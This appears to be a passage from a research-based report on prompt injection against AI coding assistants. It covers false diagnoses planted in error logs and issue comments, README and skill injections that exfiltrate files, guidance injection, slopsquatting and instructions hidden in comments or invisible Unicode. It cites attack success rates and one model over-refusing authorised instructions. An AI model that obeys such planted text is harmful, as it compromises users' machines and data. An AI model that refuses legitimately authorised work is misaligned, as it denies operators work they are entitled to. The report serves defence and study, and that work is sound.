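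If a step fails, the assistant may look for other people who had the same error, for example in GitHub issue threads, where anyone with an account can write. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that compared the error messages in an issue with the project's code. Attackers could report an invented error and get the assistant to change its copy of the code to match the report.

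A comment can also appear to come from someone else. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), three coding assistants mistook an attacker's issue comment for the maintainer's fix. All three asked for approval before running the command, but they justified it as the maintainer's advice, which gave the user a false reason to agree.

Social media posts and replies from other tools can carry fake errors too. Unit 42 simulated a user who asked an assistant to write code for analysing posts collected from X. One post contained a fake error message followed by instructions, and the assistant put a backdoor in the code. In a test attack from *VIGIL* (2026), a tool that should return a file instead returns a notice about a system restriction, with an instruction to send the next payment to a different recipient.

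Attacks of this kind seem rare on GitHub so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, code proposals and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an assistant. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the assistants that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated builds, not people installing software. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

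However, the census counted only hidden text, so it would not include a false diagnosis written in plain view. Removing hidden comments would not stop such a diagnosis either.

### A stranger's line in the error log

The visitor who could plant a false permission error in the log could also use the log to suggest a harmful fix. To do this, the visitor asks the web service for a page that doesn't exist, and the service logs the requested address. In that address, the visitor claims that the viewer's current release can't read this server's logs but an older release can. The older release has a known security flaw.

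At step 4, the assistant reads the log to find out why the trial run showed an empty screen. The cause is innocent, perhaps a wrong folder name in the settings. The assistant finds a line in the log with an explanation that fits. Like the permission error, the line contains no instruction for the assistant to disregard, and the assistant decides to install the older release.

Most of the checks described so far would pass. The guide's hash hasn't changed, and the older release is a genuine package with a valid signature. The sandbox permits downloads from that registry. If the runtime asks for approval, the developer sees a familiar package name and a sensible reason. A lockfile that pins the viewer's version would help, unless the assistant changes the lockfile as part of the repair. The pre-install check from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* examines versions, so it should also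 catch the downgrade if the flaw is listed in a public database.

Once the older release is running, the visitor can attack it through the same log, because a log viewer processes whatever the log contains. The visitor would need luck to guess which viewer the developer is installing. A claim about the web server would need less luck, because outsiders can often discover a server's type and version.

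### Experiments with logs and error messages

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on AI operations tools. These tools read a system's telemetry (its logs, performance measurements and records of requests), diagnose faults, and propose or apply a fix. The simulated attacker had no login or inside knowledge. A program found the application's public addresses and sent malformed requests with the attacker's text in as many fields as possible, so that some of it would end up in the error records. The text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a matching fix. The large number of errors also set off the alert that started the AI tool.

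The experiment covered three test applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. The fixes were to add an attacker's package source, return to a vulnerable version of a program, or weaken a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times, for 180 trials. The attack counted as successful if the tool proposed the attacker's fix, and it succeeded in 90% of trials on average. Another model judged whether the proposed fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

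The attack's success depended on its wording. Pasquini and colleagues also tried attaching a harmful fix to ten standard prompt-injection phrases, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and the tool identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. It apparently detected attempts to override its task but not a false answer to the question it was working on. The tools also looked up the server's exact version and added it to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer.

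*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build records, and ran each one five times per model. He also used ten harmless records for comparison. The models could read the records and issue commands, but the test system intercepted the commands before they took effect. The table gives the results when the models had permission to fix problems.

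| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
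| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks immune in the first column, but it issued other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attack trials and none after harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one. Much of its 15.6% may therefore reflect a general tendency to act on what it reads in logs, although that can't explain the commands it copied exactly.

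A model could also notice an attack without fully resisting it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a suspicious command, removed the attacker's web address and issued the rest, which would have changed a live setting. GPT-4o resisted a planted command labelled as a system override in all five trials, but obeyed another in all five when the log included an official-looking procedure number. Microsoft's detection software caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same text outside a log.

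These results seem to conflict with the error-message test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, in which every assistant was suspicious of a package that an error message suggested. But the assistants in that test were mostly newer, and they can check an unfamiliar package name. The test also asked them to install a project, whereas an operations tool's job is to find a cause and a fix in the logs. Step 4 of the log viewer's guide gives the assistant that same job, at least for a while.

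Current coding assistants still follow some planted text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases with instructions planted in emails, files and web pages, and reports attack success rates of 23.3% against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code. The difference is about two cases, which is weak evidence about which assistant is safer.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) also measured how often the assistant raised an alert. When users asked Codex with GPT-5.5 to prepare a project's environment, instructions in a configuration file succeeded in 25% of runs, and Codex raised an alert in 32.5%. When users asked it to run the project's tests, instructions in a test file succeeded in 45% of runs, and alerts fell to 2.5%. The instructions succeeded less often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (5.6% and 12.5%), but its alert rate also fell from the first task to the second. The task and the file changed together,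 so either could explain the differences between the two tests. In either case, a developer can't assume that nothing was wrong because a trial run finished without an alert.

Averages like these can hide large differences between attacks and between models. In *GitInject* (2026), which tested attacks on AI assistants in automated GitHub workflows, each attack worked against a given model in either all five runs or none. One attack, through a project's AGENTS.md file, always worked against GPT-5 and never against GPT-5.4. An attacker who finds text that works can therefore expect it to keep working until someone changes the model or the workflow.

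### When the guide leaves something out

Suppose step 2 tells the assistant to install the viewer "and the plug-in for your web server" but doesn't name the plug-in. The assistant can search for the name, which brings in more text from strangers, or rely on what it learned in training. Models that do the latter sometimes name a package that doesn't exist.

Trying to install a package that doesn't exist normally fails and does no harm. But anyone can register an unused name, and the same command will then install whatever they put there. Registering names that models tend to invent is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

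Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. He put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. These figures replace higher ones in earlier versions of the paper, which had counted some correct names as inventions. A 2024 study that used the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, was level with the commercial models at 4.8%.

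Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered as real packages within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. Multiplying this rate by the share of package mentions that are invented gives about a one-in-2,000 chance that a package mentioned from memory is invented and has since been registered. This estimate is rough because the share of invented packages is based on mentions, while the registration rate is based on distinct names. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so many of the registrations may be harmless.

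An attacker would choose package names that several models invent. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and these made up about 42% of all invented mentions. The registries block some of these names, and only one had been registered by the end of the study, as an empty package. Still, a few well-chosen names could reach users of several companies' models. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that finding the names would cost about $1,160.

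He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it, so his figures exclude lookalike packages that already exist. Those are the more immediate danger because the installation succeeds. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small coding models that run on the user's own computer, reports that half of the wrong names the models produced already belonged to lookalikes or low-quality packages in Python's registry, so checking that a package exists would not have caught them.

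Churilov tested models without search tools and notes that looking packages up could eliminate invented names. An assistant with web access may therefore invent fewer names, but it then depends on whatever the search returns, including forum posts in which attackers recommend packages they have registered.

### What a careful author can do

A publisher can't control what strangers write, but can reduce how much of it the assistant reads and how much the assistant has to work out for itself. For the log viewer, the changes might look like this:

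| Original step | Safer version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Install the viewer and a suitable plug-in | Give the registry, exact name, version and hash of each package | The version may later need a security fix |
| Read the error log | Run a supplied command that prints only the time, error code and number of errors | The cause may be in a field that the command leaves out |
| Check that the trial run worked | State the expected output, and stop if the result differs | A faulty or hostile package can print the expected output |
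| Consult the troubleshooting page | List known errors and their fixes in the guide | The author can't foresee every error |

The second change is the most effective against the visitor's false diagnosis, but the command has to filter the log before the model receives it. If the assistant opens the whole file, the visitor's words enter its context window even if the guide includes an instruction to ignore certain fields.

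Pasquini and colleagues tested a more thorough version of this idea. Before the AI tool runs, their defence sends a marker string through every public input of the application to find which telemetry fields it reaches. It then replaces those fields' contents with placeholders such as "User#12". The tool can still see that one user caused many errors, but not what the user wrote. None of their attacks succeeded when repeated with this defence in place, and they found that the tool could still do its job. They acknowledge that the defence can miss fields, works poorly on records with no regular structure, and does nothing about text that arrives another way. A guide's author also has the problem that each reader's web service may log different things.

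Some evidence also supports the instruction to stop when something unexpected happens. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not execute any fixes, the rate at which they issued the planted command fell to 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. But that instruction was part of the assistant's own setup, and models may be less likely to follow it in a stranger's guide. It also leaves the decision to the developer, who may believe the false diagnosis in the report.

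None of this wording is enforceable, so if the narrow command in step 4 shows nothing useful, an assistant may still open the full log to finish the job. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers an AI system's behaviour untrustworthy once the system has received any third-party input. He says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. Only the developer and the runtime can impose such limits, though a guide's author can ask for them.

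## How often do assistants carry out harmful steps?

An attacker who controls the guide can add a harmful step to it, while an outsider who plants a line in the error log has to persuade the assistant to do something the guide doesn't mention. Researchers usually measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the assistant carries out the attacker's intended action. For harmful instructions in READMEs and skills, published rates range from under 10% to 96%. Both the models and the tests differ, and some of the highest rates count an attack as successful when the result falls well short of theft.

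### Stealing a file through a README

Kao and colleagues got an AI agent to leak private data in up to 85% of trials by planting instructions in README files. Their test collection, ReadSecBench, uses the READMEs of 500 GitHub projects in five programming languages. Each README's setup or requirements section contains an added instruction to send a private file to an outsider. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can operate a terminal, a browser and the file system. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server run by the researchers. Uploading the wrong file or a placeholder counted as a failure.

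The researchers varied the wording of the instruction, the kind of action and the number of links between the README and the instruction. The assistant followed direct commands most often, team requests and appeals to company policy less often, and suggestions least often, since it tended to treat them as optional. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference.

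The kind of action mattered more. The table shows how many of seven trials succeeded for three actions.

| Action | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file to an online document service | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy it to a remote server from the terminal | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Email it to an outsider | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

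The assistant was apparently wary of email but not of an upload that would do the same harm. Kao and colleagues also conclude that a single link makes the assistant less cautious and that deeper nesting makes it more cautious again. The evidence for the effect of a single link is a difference of one success, with only seven trials per cell. The drop in successes beyond two links is larger, at least for uploads, but the assistant may have stopped opening files before it found the instruction.

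They suggest that assistants follow at most one level of links. An attacker could still put harmful steps in the README or on a page it links to, and for uploads and terminal copies, those placements worked in six or seven out of seven trials.

The 85% figure is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025 and is now several generations old. To check whether other models behaved similarly, the researchers gave 150 of the READMEs each to Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulation. The models could call a set of ready-made functions, some of which would have leaked data, and they called one of those in 46–79% of cases, depending on the model. No file left a machine in this test, so these figures show how often the models tried to comply and aren't comparable with the 85%.

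Three other agent systems tried to follow the instructions but did not complete the theft. One of them, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued the command to copy it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. The same model behaviour can therefore count as a successful attack under one runtime and a failed one under another.

### What reviewers and detectors noticed

Human readers also missed the injected instructions. Kao and colleagues recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 from a European university, most of them in technical fields, and gave each of them three READMEs. Nobody identified the injected instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader reported nothing abnormal. In 18, the reader complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing, and in three, the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

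However, the researchers had asked people for sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They deliberately did not mention security, because they wanted to find out what people notice in ordinary reading. The result is good evidence that someone skimming a README for clarity will miss a harmful step, but weak evidence about a developer checking whether a guide is safe.

They also tested automatic detectors on harmless READMEs, READMEs with a harmful instruction, and READMEs that only linked to one. The models received a minimal prompt asking whether the README was safe and why. The other two detectors in the table are rule-based or specialised scanners from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit.

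| Detector | Flagged harmless READMEs | Flagged direct injections | Flagged injections behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |

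Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of detector is reliable without an unacceptable false-positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged). Their conclusion is fair for the scanners. The banned-words scanner caught everything, but its default list includes "test" and "hello", which are common in harmless READMEs.

The conclusion seems too pessimistic for the best models, three of which caught 80–90% of direct injections with no false alarms. But all the results are multiples of 10%, which suggests the test used only about ten files per category. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of harmless files on average would still flag none in a sample of ten about one time in ten.

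The detector's weakness against injections behind a link may be easier to fix than the paper implies. If the detector received only the README, the text it judged didn't contain the harmful instruction. A detector that also received the linked page might do nearly as well as it does on direct injections, provided the page doesn't change afterwards.

### Blatant and context-dependent instructions

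Any user would object to having their private files stolen, but the request to upload the log viewer's diagnostic logs could be legitimate. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of instruction, using 23 skills for tasks such as editing documents and managing email. Thirty of the injections were blatant ones that no assistant should carry out, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom or sending phishing messages to all their contacts. Another 41 could be harmful or legitimate depending on context, such as backing up each edited document to a named server. Pairing the injections with user tasks gave 202 test pairs.

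The researchers ran the context-dependent injections under three conditions. The assistant had either no relevant policy, a rule against the action in its standing instructions, or a rule there that authorised it, in which case carrying out the instruction is correct. The models ran in their developers' coding assistants (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI). The table shows how often each model carried out the injected instruction.

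| Model | Blatant | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, forbidden | Context-dependent, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
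| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its running text gives 41–79% for context-dependent injections without a policy, where the full table gives 8.6–67.6%. The tables also cover slightly more than 202 pairs.)

On average, these eight models carried out blatant injections almost as often (38%) as context-dependent ones without a policy (41%). Two of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out the blatant ones more often.

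A likely reason is that "blatant" describes an injection's effect, not its wording. One of these injections looked like an integrity check on the user's databases but deleted them in the last step. Others were instructions to run a script with a harmless name. Attacks that used a script succeeded more often than those written out in SKILL.md (62.8% versus 53.7% for blatant injections, and 71.8% versus 53.8% for context-dependent ones). In many cases, the models ran the script without reading it first.

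The policies had a limited effect. For the log upload, a good assistant would comply when the developer's employer allows it and decline when the employer forbids it, so the last two columns should differ widely. Among the 11 models in the full results, the largest gap was about 30 percentage points. The wording of the rules may be part of the problem. Schmotz and colleagues' printed example forbids transfers to "unapproved destinations" without listing the approved ones, and an assistant could reasonably assume that a skill's "central server" was approved. Such a rule would probably work better if it listed the permitted addresses.

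By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 was too cautious, carrying out only 1.4% of the *authorised* instructions. In one run, it labelled the authorisation itself a prompt injection because the same outside address appeared in both the policy and the skill. This caution makes the model harder to attack, but it would frustrate an organisation that really did back up its documents this way.

A low attack success rate can also reflect limited ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant model in the table, but without a policy it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest completion rate, largely because many of the skill files were too long for it to read in full.

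The models were much better at recognising a harmful skill when asked to assess it. Schmotz and colleagues showed several models a skill's text and scripts and asked whether they would recommend it. GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 95.6% of the clean skills and only 7.4% of the injected ones, yet it carried out 42.7% of the blatant injections while working on tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 91.2%, 10.3% and 46.3%. The comparison is rough because the two tests did not use identical sets of injections, but it suggests that many failures happen because the assistant is busy with the user's task, not because it can't recognise the harm.

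Attackers can also improve their chances by trying several versions. When the researchers put each blatant injection in five different places in a skill, 66.7% of the injections worked at least once against Sonnet 4.5 and 38.9% against GPT-5.2. Position in the file mattered more than the user's task. This differs from the result for READMEs, perhaps because some skills were very long, such as the one for presentations, which had about 253,000 characters.

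### Guidance that contains no command

A skill can also influence an assistant without telling it to do anything. OpenClaw lets skills add documents to the assistant's context when it starts. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this feature for an attack they call guidance injection. The attacker writes a document that describes a harmful action as good practice, then waits for a vague request that the action seems to fit. For example, the document might describe a project's version history as clutter that developers routinely delete. When the user asks for help freeing disk space, the assistant deletes the history.

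The researchers wrote 26 such skills and tried each with two ordinary requests on six models, for 312 runs in all. The runs took place on a simulated developer's computer with fake credentials and projects. The attacks' success rate ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%, depending on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most vulnerable and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant overall. Claude Opus 4.6 was vulnerable only to recommendations of malicious packages.

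Only ten of the 26 skills were designed to make the assistant act on the machine. Eight were designed to make it give unsafe advice, and these counted as successful if the advice appeared in the answer without a suitable warning. The other eight inserted advertising or branding, such as a sponsor's message after a weather report. These are all real harms, but 64.2% should not be read as the chance of a compromised machine.

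Some of the successes may also have happened without an attack. When the researchers ran the requests on DeepSeek-V3 without injected guidance, half of those about persistence (changes that outlast the session) and 22% of those about leaking data still counted as successes. They did not run this comparison for the other models.

Such runs can be hard to judge. In one case study, a user asked for help moving to a new computer, and the assistant packed SSH keys, cloud credentials and project passwords into a single archive. Liu and colleagues call this complete credential theft, but they don't describe any of the files leaving the machine, and someone moving to a new computer would need most of them. It would become theft if a later step sent the archive to the attacker.

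The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 78 requests and success rates of up to 89%, but the abstract, evaluation and conclusion support a total of 52 requests, and the abstract and conclusion give a maximum success rate of about 64%. The study is good evidence that an assistant can pick up harmful habits from background text, but it doesn't measure precisely how often this happens.

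### Intentions counted as successes

The highest rates come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), a study that Australian researchers carried out with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers use coding assistants. The researchers started with 471 Linux commands from a library that security teams use to simulate attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocuous description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step to complete before starting work.

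The researchers asked two assistants to review a project's files and available skills, then build a simple web app. Both assistants could act without approval. The attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI, running on Gemini 3 Flash, and in 71.6–74.0% with Qwen Code. The choice of model used to write the description made little difference.

But a run counted as a success if the assistant *said* it would carry out the preflight step. The researchers confirmed that the command ran in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to the test, which stopped each assistant after 120 seconds and restricted what it could change. They consider security to have failed once the assistant states its intention. This is reasonable for an assistant that needs no approval, since little would stop it from carrying out the step. However, an assistant may announce a step, open the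 script and then refuse to continue, and a run that ended before the refusal would still count as a success.

Deciding what an assistant intended was hard. Three small language models judged each run by majority vote. Their individual verdicts gave success rates of 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4% for Qwen Code, and the models agreed no more often than chance would predict. A researcher then checked a sample by hand, which led to an estimate of 70.9%. The majority vote therefore seems to have been about right, though the most lenient or the strictest judge alone would have been far off.

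It is doubtful that the rates Yang and colleagues report are a lower bound. Their paper describes them as one because attackers could use subtler methods than a preflight step, but Kao and colleagues found that direct commands worked better than softer phrasing, so "mandatory" may be close to the most effective wording. The rates also count intentions, so as a measure of harm done they are more like an upper bound for this particular attack.

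The assistants explicitly recognised the step as unsafe in only 1.99% of all runs. More often, an attack failed because the assistant never mentioned the step or mentioned it and moved on. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step because it was unrelated to building a web app, which may help explain why it followed only 38.5% of the commands for exfiltration (sending private data out), compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. An attacker could probably avoid such refusals by choosing a step that looks relevant, such as uploading the logs of a log viewer.

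### The newest models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones resist prompt injection better in their developers' tests. These results come mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, such as Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

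No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. This calculation also doesn't account for real attackers, who can look for a method that the testers missed.

Anthropic reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is more robust than Sonnet 4.6. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show higher failure rates when attacks arrive through tools and outside content than when they are direct.

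None of these results, as reported, concerns a guide that the user asked the assistant to follow. In a typical browser test, the user requests one task and hidden text on a page contains instructions for another, so a model can get a perfect score by ignoring every instruction on the page. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a setup guide would fail to do what the user asked.

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on both general prompt injections and injections in skills. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. In *Skill-Inject*, the same model carried out 15.9% of the blatant injections and 26.6% of the context-dependent ones without a policy. Schmotz and colleagues had not tuned their injections to any model, yet these worked three to six times as often as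 Gray Swan's strong attacks. The tests differ in other ways, so this ratio can't be used to convert scores for newer models. But the results suggest that a model can score low on a general injection test and still follow injected instructions in a skill much more often.

*Beyond the Payload* probably has the closest figure for a fairly recent model doing setup work. In its tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 followed instructions planted in a configuration file in 25% of runs. Opus 5 may well do better, but its browser score isn't enough to establish that.

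### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These percentages can't be used to rank assistants across different tests, because the same model's percentage changes with the test, as the table shows. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported by VentureBeat, and are for the model without additional safeguards.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
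| Gemini 3 Flash | Blatant injections in skills (Schmotz and colleagues) | 1 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | "Mandatory preflight" steps (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 95.5–96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks (The Decoder) | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks (The Decoder) | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment (VentureBeat) | 200 | 0% |
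| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a graphical screen (VentureBeat) | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a graphical screen (VentureBeat) | 200 | 78.6% |

Both tests of Gemini 3 Flash used the same product, Gemini CLI. One counted evidence that the harmful instruction had taken effect, while the other also counted a statement of intent. The attacks differed too, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap between their results comes from the scoring and how much from the attacks.

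The number of attempts can matter even more. Going from one attempt to 100 raised the rate for Opus 4.5 from 4.7% to 63%. A model whose developer reports single attempts can therefore look safer than a better model whose developer reports the result after many.

For Opus 4.6, the largest difference came from the setting. The 0% rate for coding in a constrained environment might reassure someone who uses it only that way, but it is no reason to expect the same result when the assistant clicks through a publisher's website to install something. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate for screen control after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%, so the configuration tested also has to match the user's own.

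Developers don't all publish results for the same thing. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found differences that make quick comparisons misleading. Meta, for example, reports that two of its protective tools together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark. A user who runs a Meta model without those tools doesn't get that reduction.

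Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Schmotz and colleagues gave every model the same skills and injections, so it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.5 was more resistant to those attacks than Gemini 3 Flash. But each model ran in its own developer's runtime, so the result applies to the model and runtime together.

### What a 2% rate means over 1,000 runs

A low attack success rate can still produce many compromises if enough runs are exposed, meaning that the assistant encounters a hostile instruction. The expected number is:

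*exposed runs × attack success rate = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20*

If each exposed run has a 2% chance of compromise and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in 50 runs is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Anthropic says of its own browser extension that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

The 20 compromises may not be evenly spread. In *GitInject*, each attack worked against a given model either every time or never. If hostile guides behave the same way, a 2% average could mean that, for a particular assistant, 98 guides out of 100 are harmless and the other two compromise everyone who follows them. The expected total is the same if each guide has the same number of users, but an attacker can test many versions in private and publish only one that works. The average over all versions would then greatly understate the danger.

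The 2.0% for Opus 5 allows the attacker 15 attempts, so it is also not a rate per run. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.13%, and 1,000 single attempts would produce one or two compromises instead of 20. The 2.0% figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying against the same target.

Most runs are not exposed to a malicious skill. The survey that confirmed each case found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that rate, people choosing at random would need to install about 627,000 skills to get 1,000 malicious ones. But people don't choose at random, and a malicious skill that reaches a registry's trending list, as the Paperclip clones did, can produce 1,000 exposed runs very quickly.

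## Can a person check a guide before approving it?

A developer who reads a guide before the assistant does can reject a hostile one, even if it would easily have fooled the assistant. This only works if the developer reads the same text that the assistant receives, and the two often differ.

### One guide, two texts

People usually read a web page or README as a browser displays it. According to Nakibly and Babo, most assistants that work on GitHub instead receive the source, which is everything the author wrote. A maintainer and their assistant can therefore see different content in the same document.

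The simplest case is a comment, a note in the source that browsers never display and that authors use for reminders to other editors. Styling can also hide text, for instance by giving it the colour of the background or placing it outside the visible area. GitHub strips such styling from READMEs, but some package registries, documentation sites and editor previews keep it. Text that is visible on GitHub can therefore be hidden when someone reads the same README elsewhere.

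Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Many have ordinary uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian. One group can spell out an English message that takes up no space on the screen. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this on a real skill from OpenAI and notes that some models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, are known to read such characters as instructions.

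Other text is visible in principle, but few people read far enough to see it. In a test for Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), testers put a harmful passage far down a skill file, where they note a user could easily miss it on the registry's page. A person installing a skill may also see only its name and description, while the assistant loads the full instructions. *Spooky Skills* (ramimac.me) warns that those instructions can do something completely different.

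| Where the texts differ | What the person sees | What the model may receive | How a reviewer can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Nothing | The whole comment | Open the source, or GitHub's raw view |
| Styling | Nothing | The hidden passage | Open the source |
| Invisible characters | Nothing | A message spelled out in them | Use an editor or scanner that marks unusual characters |
| Very long files | The first screen or two | Much more of the file | Check the file's size and read to the end |
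| Skill listings | A name and description | All the instructions | Read SKILL.md and every file it refers to |
| A server that answers visitors differently | One version of the page | Another version | Save one copy and give the assistant that copy |

The last remedy also helps with other rows in the table. If the developer saves the source, reads it in a plain text editor and has the assistant work from the saved file, neither comments nor styling can hide anything. The developer would still need a tool only to find invisible characters.

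### How often guides hide something

VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files for malware, reported in October 2026 that some malicious skills hide their instructions from human reviewers. The report, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, follows an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. That figure counts all the skills in the collection, not only those with hidden text. Because people tend to submit files that worry them, the share of these skills with hidden instructions would be a poor estimate of a user's chance of encountering one.

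VirusTotal offers reviewers a tool called Code Insight. According to VirusTotal (2026), a model reads the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md and then any scripts it refers to, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of its description. The model looks for downloads of outside code, access to sensitive data, network connections and text that could push an assistant into unsafe behaviour.

Nakibly and Babo's census gives a better idea of how common concealment is in public guides. Besides searching issues and comments, they collected the READMEs of the two million most-starred projects on GitHub in June 2026. They found hidden text in 102,355 of them, or 5.1%. A model flagged passages that could steer an assistant in 1,864 of these projects, and the researchers reviewed every flagged passage by hand. About 94% of the 1,864 projects had nothing aimed at assistants. Most of the flagged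 text was left over from documentation software or written as notes to human editors.

That left 107 projects, including one found when the researchers themselves decoded invisible characters. In 80 of them, the hidden text steered what an assistant would write or read, for example by telling it to load the project's documentation. In 23, it restricted assistants or asked them to identify themselves. Only four contained attacks, and two of those were copies of the other two in renamed versions of the same projects.

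Both attacks are a problem for anyone who trusts a guide because of its publisher. In one, the project's own lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction for visiting assistants to buy a digital token. The other used a setup guide that the user can't see to instruct any coding assistant to carry out a long download, launch and training sequence "without asking the user for confirmation". This may have been meant as a convenience, but it removes the user's chance to object.

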